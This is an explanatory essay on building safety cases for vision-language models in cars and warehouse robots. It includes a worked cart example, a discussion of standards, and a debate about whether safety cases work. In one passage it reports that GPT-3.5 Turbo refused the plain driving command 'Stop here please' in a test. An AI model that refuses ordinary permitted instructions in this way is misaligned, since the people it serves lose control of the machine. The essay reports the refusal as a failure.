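Engineers start a safety case with a claim about the whole machine and break it into smaller claims until a test or analysis can support each one directly. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump, where the top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The engineers first define which pump they mean, what counts as routine use and what "adequately safe" means. They then write one claim for each known hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Many engineers draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to their context and evidence.

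The argument fails if the list of hazards is incomplete. In Hawkins's example, the list omits allergic reactions to a pump's materials, and experience with earlier pumps reveals the omission. Hawkins therefore wants engineers to look for challenges each time they divide a claim. One kind of challenge is a rebuttal, which is evidence that the claim is false. If a safety case allows a VLM to overestimate gaps by at most 25%, a 1-metre gap reported as 1.6 metres is a rebuttal. Another kind is an undercutting challenge, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the test images came from a different camera, the claim might still be true, but the tests would not support it.

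Some claims depend on what people do after delivery. For example, a laser scanner may detect people reliably only if someone cleans it every week. Hawkins puts such assumptions in a separate operational argument, so that the people running the machine can see which ones they have to keep true. The cleaning records will not exist until the machine is in use, so a safety case cannot be complete at delivery.

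### The SimLingo safety case

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) provide reusable safety case templates for cars that follow their users' instructions. They tried the templates on SimLingo, a VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera. In their hazard analysis, they considered how SimLingo's five functions could fail in nine situations, such as overtaking or reversing. They also added "safe events", the expected results of instructions that the car should follow.

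One pattern supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts suitable ones. Each divides its claim by driving situation. At an intersection, for example, the car has to reject an instruction that would cause a crash. Yu and colleagues filled in both patterns for SimLingo, under the top claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The context they state includes the simulator, the camera, and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

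The same safety case also claims that SimLingo processes camera information properly, and a distance estimate would belong under that claim. Neither pattern develops the claim or sets a limit on how far the model may misjudge the distance to a pedestrian. Yu and colleagues leave inconsistent perception and the handling of uncertainty to future work. A carmaker would also need evidence from real streets. Yu and colleagues' procedure searches the system's documents for evidence to support each of the smallest claims, but it has no explicit step for finding evidence against them.

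In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined a car that uses a language model to turn spoken commands into actions. They built a safety argument about a single hazard, delayed steering, and marked the parts they could not complete. An assessor can do more with an argument whose gaps are marked than with one that only looks finished. In a test with 30 commands, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the request "Stop here please". Three of the four models took between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds on average from speech to command. The slowest response from the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds. The test is too small to give failure rates, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

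### A warehouse robot that passes people

The example below combines the standards and test results discussed so far. It is not an existing standard, and its numbers are illustrative.

A driverless cart 0.8 metres wide carries boxes through a warehouse. When a worker stands at a shelf, the control program sends a camera image to a VLM and asks how wide the gap is between the worker and the opposite shelf. The cart needs 0.1 metres of space beside the shelf and 0.3 metres beside the worker, so the gap must be at least 1.2 metres. The cart enters only if the model reports at least 1.5 metres. A safety-rated laser scanner at ankle height can stop the cart by itself.

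The top claim is that the cart does not injure people when it passes them. Eight smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Support in standards | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The cart uses the estimate only in listed aisles, with the lights on and only trained adults present. | ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks; IEC TS 62998-1 requires limits of use for protective sensors. | Logs show the cart passing visitors or using the estimate in the dark. |
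| 2. If the model overestimates the gap by up to 25%, the worker still has enough space. | None sets this limit; ISO 13855 has a related method for people approaching a machine. | Workers who turn around with a box often move more than 0.3 metres into the aisle. |
| 3. In each listed posture and level of light, at most 1% of estimates are more than 25% too high. | IEC TS 62998-1 sets minimum coverage, but not for each posture. | The model exceeds the limit in 5% of cases with crouching workers. |
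| 4. The cart waits if the answer is "unknown", unreadable or late. | IEC TS 62998-1 covers late sensor outputs; none has a specific rule for a model's refusal. | The cart drives on after a refusal or acts on an old answer. |
| 5. The scanner stops the cart in time, whatever the model reports. | ISO 13849, IEC 62061 and ISO 3691-4. | The scanner misses a worker who leans into the aisle. |
| 6. The cart uses only the tested model version, prompt, camera and settings. | General rules on software changes apply; none appears to cover prompts specifically. | A supplier's update reaches the cart without notice. |
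| 7. After any such change, the cart stops using the model until it passes the tests again. | ISO/PAS 8800 requires re-approval, but only for road vehicles. | A new version is running on the old version's test results. |
| 8. The company can reconstruct every decision to pass a worker. | No standard sets out such a record for VLMs; EU machinery law requires records for some AI systems. | After an incident, the image or the model version is missing. |

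In this design the scanner is the protective sensor, so for the VLM, IEC TS 62998-1 is a useful model and not an obligation.

#### Permitted use and tolerable error

The first claim has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the standard for industrial robots, covers both. A supervisor might, for example, send the cart down an unlisted aisle to save time. The cart could check its position against a map and stop using the distance estimate there.

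The 25% limit comes from dividing the reported width at which the cart may enter by the width it needs, 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. It is unrelated to the 25% in common benchmarks. If the workers needed 0.5 metres instead of 0.3, the required gap would be 1.4 metres, and the model could overestimate by only 7%.

#### Coverage by condition

With three postures and two levels of light, there are six conditions to test. To show with 95% confidence that the model's overestimate exceeds the limit in at most 1% of cases, the company needs 299 independent, representative measurements in each condition, with none over the limit. That makes 1,794 measurements, or about 90 hours at three minutes each.

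Abbaspour and colleagues include a similar requirement in their example of a car that checks whether it is on a suitable road. The accuracy of this check may not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads. Such a rule helps, but a model that is equally poor everywhere would also pass, so the warehouse needs the absolute limit too.

#### Late and missing answers

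Suppose the cart is moving at 1 m/s and takes the image 4 metres from the worker. It should stop 2 metres away and needs 0.5 metres to brake, so it has to start braking by the time it is 2.5 metres away. It gets there 1.5 seconds after taking the image and has to brake unless it has received a usable answer by then.

An answer that arrives after the deadline can be more dangerous than no answer. While the cart waits, the worker may step back into the aisle, and the model may then report 1.6 metres based on the old image. The program has to discard that answer and take a new image. Many late answers would make the cart nearly useless, which could tempt the company to extend the deadline, but changing that setting would require new tests.

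#### The scanner

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives a good reason for separating the scanner from the model. A robot may need to understand images and language to choose which object to approach, but range measurements are enough to tell whether moving forward would break a collision limit.

The company also has to decide whether to count on the model when calculating how reliable the scanner must be. Suppose the cart meets workers in gaps that are too narrow four times an hour. If the model misjudges all of them, the scanner has to act four times an hour, and the limit for PL d allows it to miss one case in 4 million. If the company assumes that the model misjudges only 1% of these gaps, the scanner may miss one in 40,000 of the cases where it has to act. But the model then becomes part of the safety function, and the company needs evidence for the 1% that meets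 the standard for a safety function, so it is simpler to assume that the model misjudges every gap.

Farooq and colleagues found that adding lidar and movement data can improve a VLM's judgement of whether a robot is safe. But giving the cart's VLM the scanner's data could weaken the separation between them, because a fault in the scanner could then cause errors in both.

Because of its height, the scanner can miss a worker whose head and arms are in the cart's path but whose feet are well clear of it. The VLM would be the only protection against that hazard, so the company needs a second protective sensor at chest height.

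#### Versions and records

The company can keep the model version from changing by running the model on its own computers or by using a supplier that keeps old versions available. The program should also check the version automatically. Abbaspour and colleagues use a similar check for maps, which bars their example car from driving in fully autonomous mode if it has received no map update for 24 hours and has no verified offline copy.

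For each pass, the record should contain the timestamped image, prompt, model version, raw output, scanner readings and motor commands. Without the image, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the model's distance estimate was wrong or the worker moved afterwards.

### What changes with the role of the estimate

The same model needs much stronger evidence when less stands between its answer and a person.

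| Role | Example | What the argument must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A screen shows the width to a worker who steers the cart. | The worker knows how wrong the number can be and can judge the gap without it. |
| Planning | The cart uses the estimate, and protective sensors can stop it. | The sensors protect people even if every estimate is wrong. |
| Extra monitor | The model can stop the cart but cannot override the sensors. | Nobody has weakened other protection because the monitor exists. |
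| Sole protection | The cart has no other protective sensor. | The model misses at most one in 4 million gaps that are too narrow, and always answers in time. |

The 1,794 measurements would be useful evidence for planning because they indicate how often the cart will rely on its sensors. If the model's estimates were the only protection, the measurements would fall far short of the roughly 12 million error-free cases calculated earlier for the robot arm.

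A company can change a model's role without changing the model itself. For example, if the model's on-screen advice for a cart proves good, a manager may let the cart follow it automatically. The safety case has to treat that decision as a change to the machine, even though the model's test report is still correct.

### Doubts about safety cases

A safety case can also give false confidence. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when a hot pipe ignited leaking fuel, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The aircraft had a safety case, but according to Haddon-Cave's official report, which Hawkins quotes, it "was riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the wider problem as a paperwork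 culture, in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Haddon-Cave's report also concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft, so the accident supports better safety cases as well as scepticism about them.

In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Leveson (2014) objects that confirmation bias leads to incorrect safety cases. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes research suggesting that this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to avoid. A team with a launch date might test the cart with 299 crouching workers, all in plain view. The model could pass every test without being tried on a worker half hidden behind a pallet.

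Hawkins proposes that developers look for challenges to the safety argument as part of their work, and that an independent review be added. For the cart, the company could write down what evidence would defeat its argument before testing starts, and let a separate team choose the test cases. This seems sensible, but there is little proof that it works. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, found very little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort. All three work in the field, which makes the admission more credible.

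In a follow-up message, Leveson worries that regulators are setting goals before engineers have the techniques to determine whether a system meets them. Better review cannot solve this problem. For example, when a VLM is the sole protection, no reviewer can verify a rate of one miss in 4 million from a few thousand images. A prescriptive rule such as "fit a safety-rated scanner" would be much easier to check. It would protect people's legs well, but it would not have revealed the danger to a worker leaning into the aisle.

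*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to an earlier paper by Leveson, argues that safety cases make companies take much more responsibility for their own risks, and that complying is neither cheap nor easy. For the cart, rules and safety cases can work together, since a rule can require the scanner and the safety case can examine what the scanner misses.

### Three positions on which standards should apply

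People who work on these systems disagree about whether VLMs need new standards. The dispute becomes important for the cart only if a company wants to remove the other sensors that protect the workers.

#### Extend the existing standards

Abbaspour and colleagues want carmakers to apply ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 together. The main strength of this approach is that it works for any kind of model, so engineers can treat a VLM that overestimates gaps like any other component with a functional insufficiency. They measure the remaining risk, compare it with the acceptable level and tighten the requirements if necessary, for example by raising the minimum confidence from 0.80 to 0.85.

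Feakins and colleagues point out that the approach assumes control over training data and training decisions, which buyers of general-purpose models lack. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests reward modelling as one way to keep a model's behaviour in line with human intentions, but reward modelling is expensive and usually only the model's developer can do it. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues go further and place driving features that use VLMs outside the scope of ISO 26262 and SOTIF, because these standards give too little concrete guidance on checking such features.

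That goes too far, since thin guidance on a feature does not put it outside a standard's scope. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) more carefully says that the standards recognize performance limits but leave open how engineers should expose and audit ambiguous interpretations. Supporters can also reply that a carmaker without the necessary evidence has an unfinished safety case and should not sell the feature, a conclusion that requires no new standard.

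#### Keep language models out of safety functions

*Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, an undated white paper from the automation company Omron, concludes that robot makers should use AI only in non-safety systems. Its first argument is that a safety system can compare two identical redundant channels and treat any difference as a fault, but two AI channels may give different answers to the same input when neither is broken. Its second argument is that functional safety calculations assume a constant failure rate, while an AI system's error rate changes with its inputs.

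The first argument is weaker, since developers can often make a frozen model's answers repeatable. The second applies directly to the cart, because if the model has trouble with crouching workers, it will make more errors in the week when staff restock the lower shelves.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* similarly says that AI functions cannot currently provide the necessary reliability guarantees, so the institute has developed a safety architecture to put around them. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also calls for enforcement outside the model, where the model cannot bypass it.

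But conventional sensors cannot recognise every hazard. Kim and colleagues note that a physical safety filter cannot infer when handing someone a knife is dangerous. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must clean a kitchen without mixing bleach and ammonia. If only the model can recognise the danger, a strict ban on relying on it removes the only protection.

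Supporters of the ban can reply that the model may still add restrictions from outside the safety function, as in the earlier hot drink example. Kim and colleagues propose one gate that screens plans and another that blocks unsafe movements. But the model may overlook the bleach, so to be consistent, supporters would also have to keep the robot away from such tasks until there is another safeguard.

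NVIDIA's *Build functional safety AI agents for industrial robots* provides a practical counterexample to Omron's claim that AI cannot be evaluated for safety. It reports that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland has successfully inspected a safety concept for an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Cameras and AI software monitor the area, and the forklift's safety functions engage when a person enters. This weakens the case for a blanket ban on AI but gives little support for relying on distance estimates, because detecting whether someone is inside a zone is a narrower task than measuring a gap. Inspecting a concept is also different from certifying a finished product.

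#### Write qualification rules for these models

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues propose their object-listing test as a qualification step for VLMs. Checks during operation often use a second language model as a judge, and that model can also hallucinate. Testing against human labels avoids this problem and lets engineers compare models before choosing one.

Sinha and colleagues argue more broadly for new methods. A robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old may stay within every limit on collisions and force and still create a choking hazard. However, their paper offers a research agenda rather than a set of rules.

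Kube and colleagues show that checking many models against a long list of criteria is feasible. They assessed 324 robot models on 149 industrial criteria, which required 48,276 decisions. They used a language model to help make these decisions and validated the method against expert judgements. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. The survey covers models that control robots directly, so its results do not apply to a VLM that only estimates distances.

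The main problem with qualifying a model by itself is that the danger of an error depends on the machine. The cart can tolerate an overestimate of 25%, but the same error made the car in the earlier example hit an obstacle at about 27 km/h. A general certificate might encourage companies to skip their own analysis. It could also become outdated quickly, as the models that Mahawatta Dona and colleagues tested already have.

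Qualification could avoid this problem if VLMs came with data sheets, as sensors do. The maker of a laser scanner states its range and error, and the builder of the cart decides whether they are good enough. A VLM supplier could state the model's distance errors for a particular version, prompt and camera, measured by a common method. The builder would still need a safety case, but could start from the published figures and test only what differs in its own warehouse. As of early December 2026, no standard appears to define such a data sheet.
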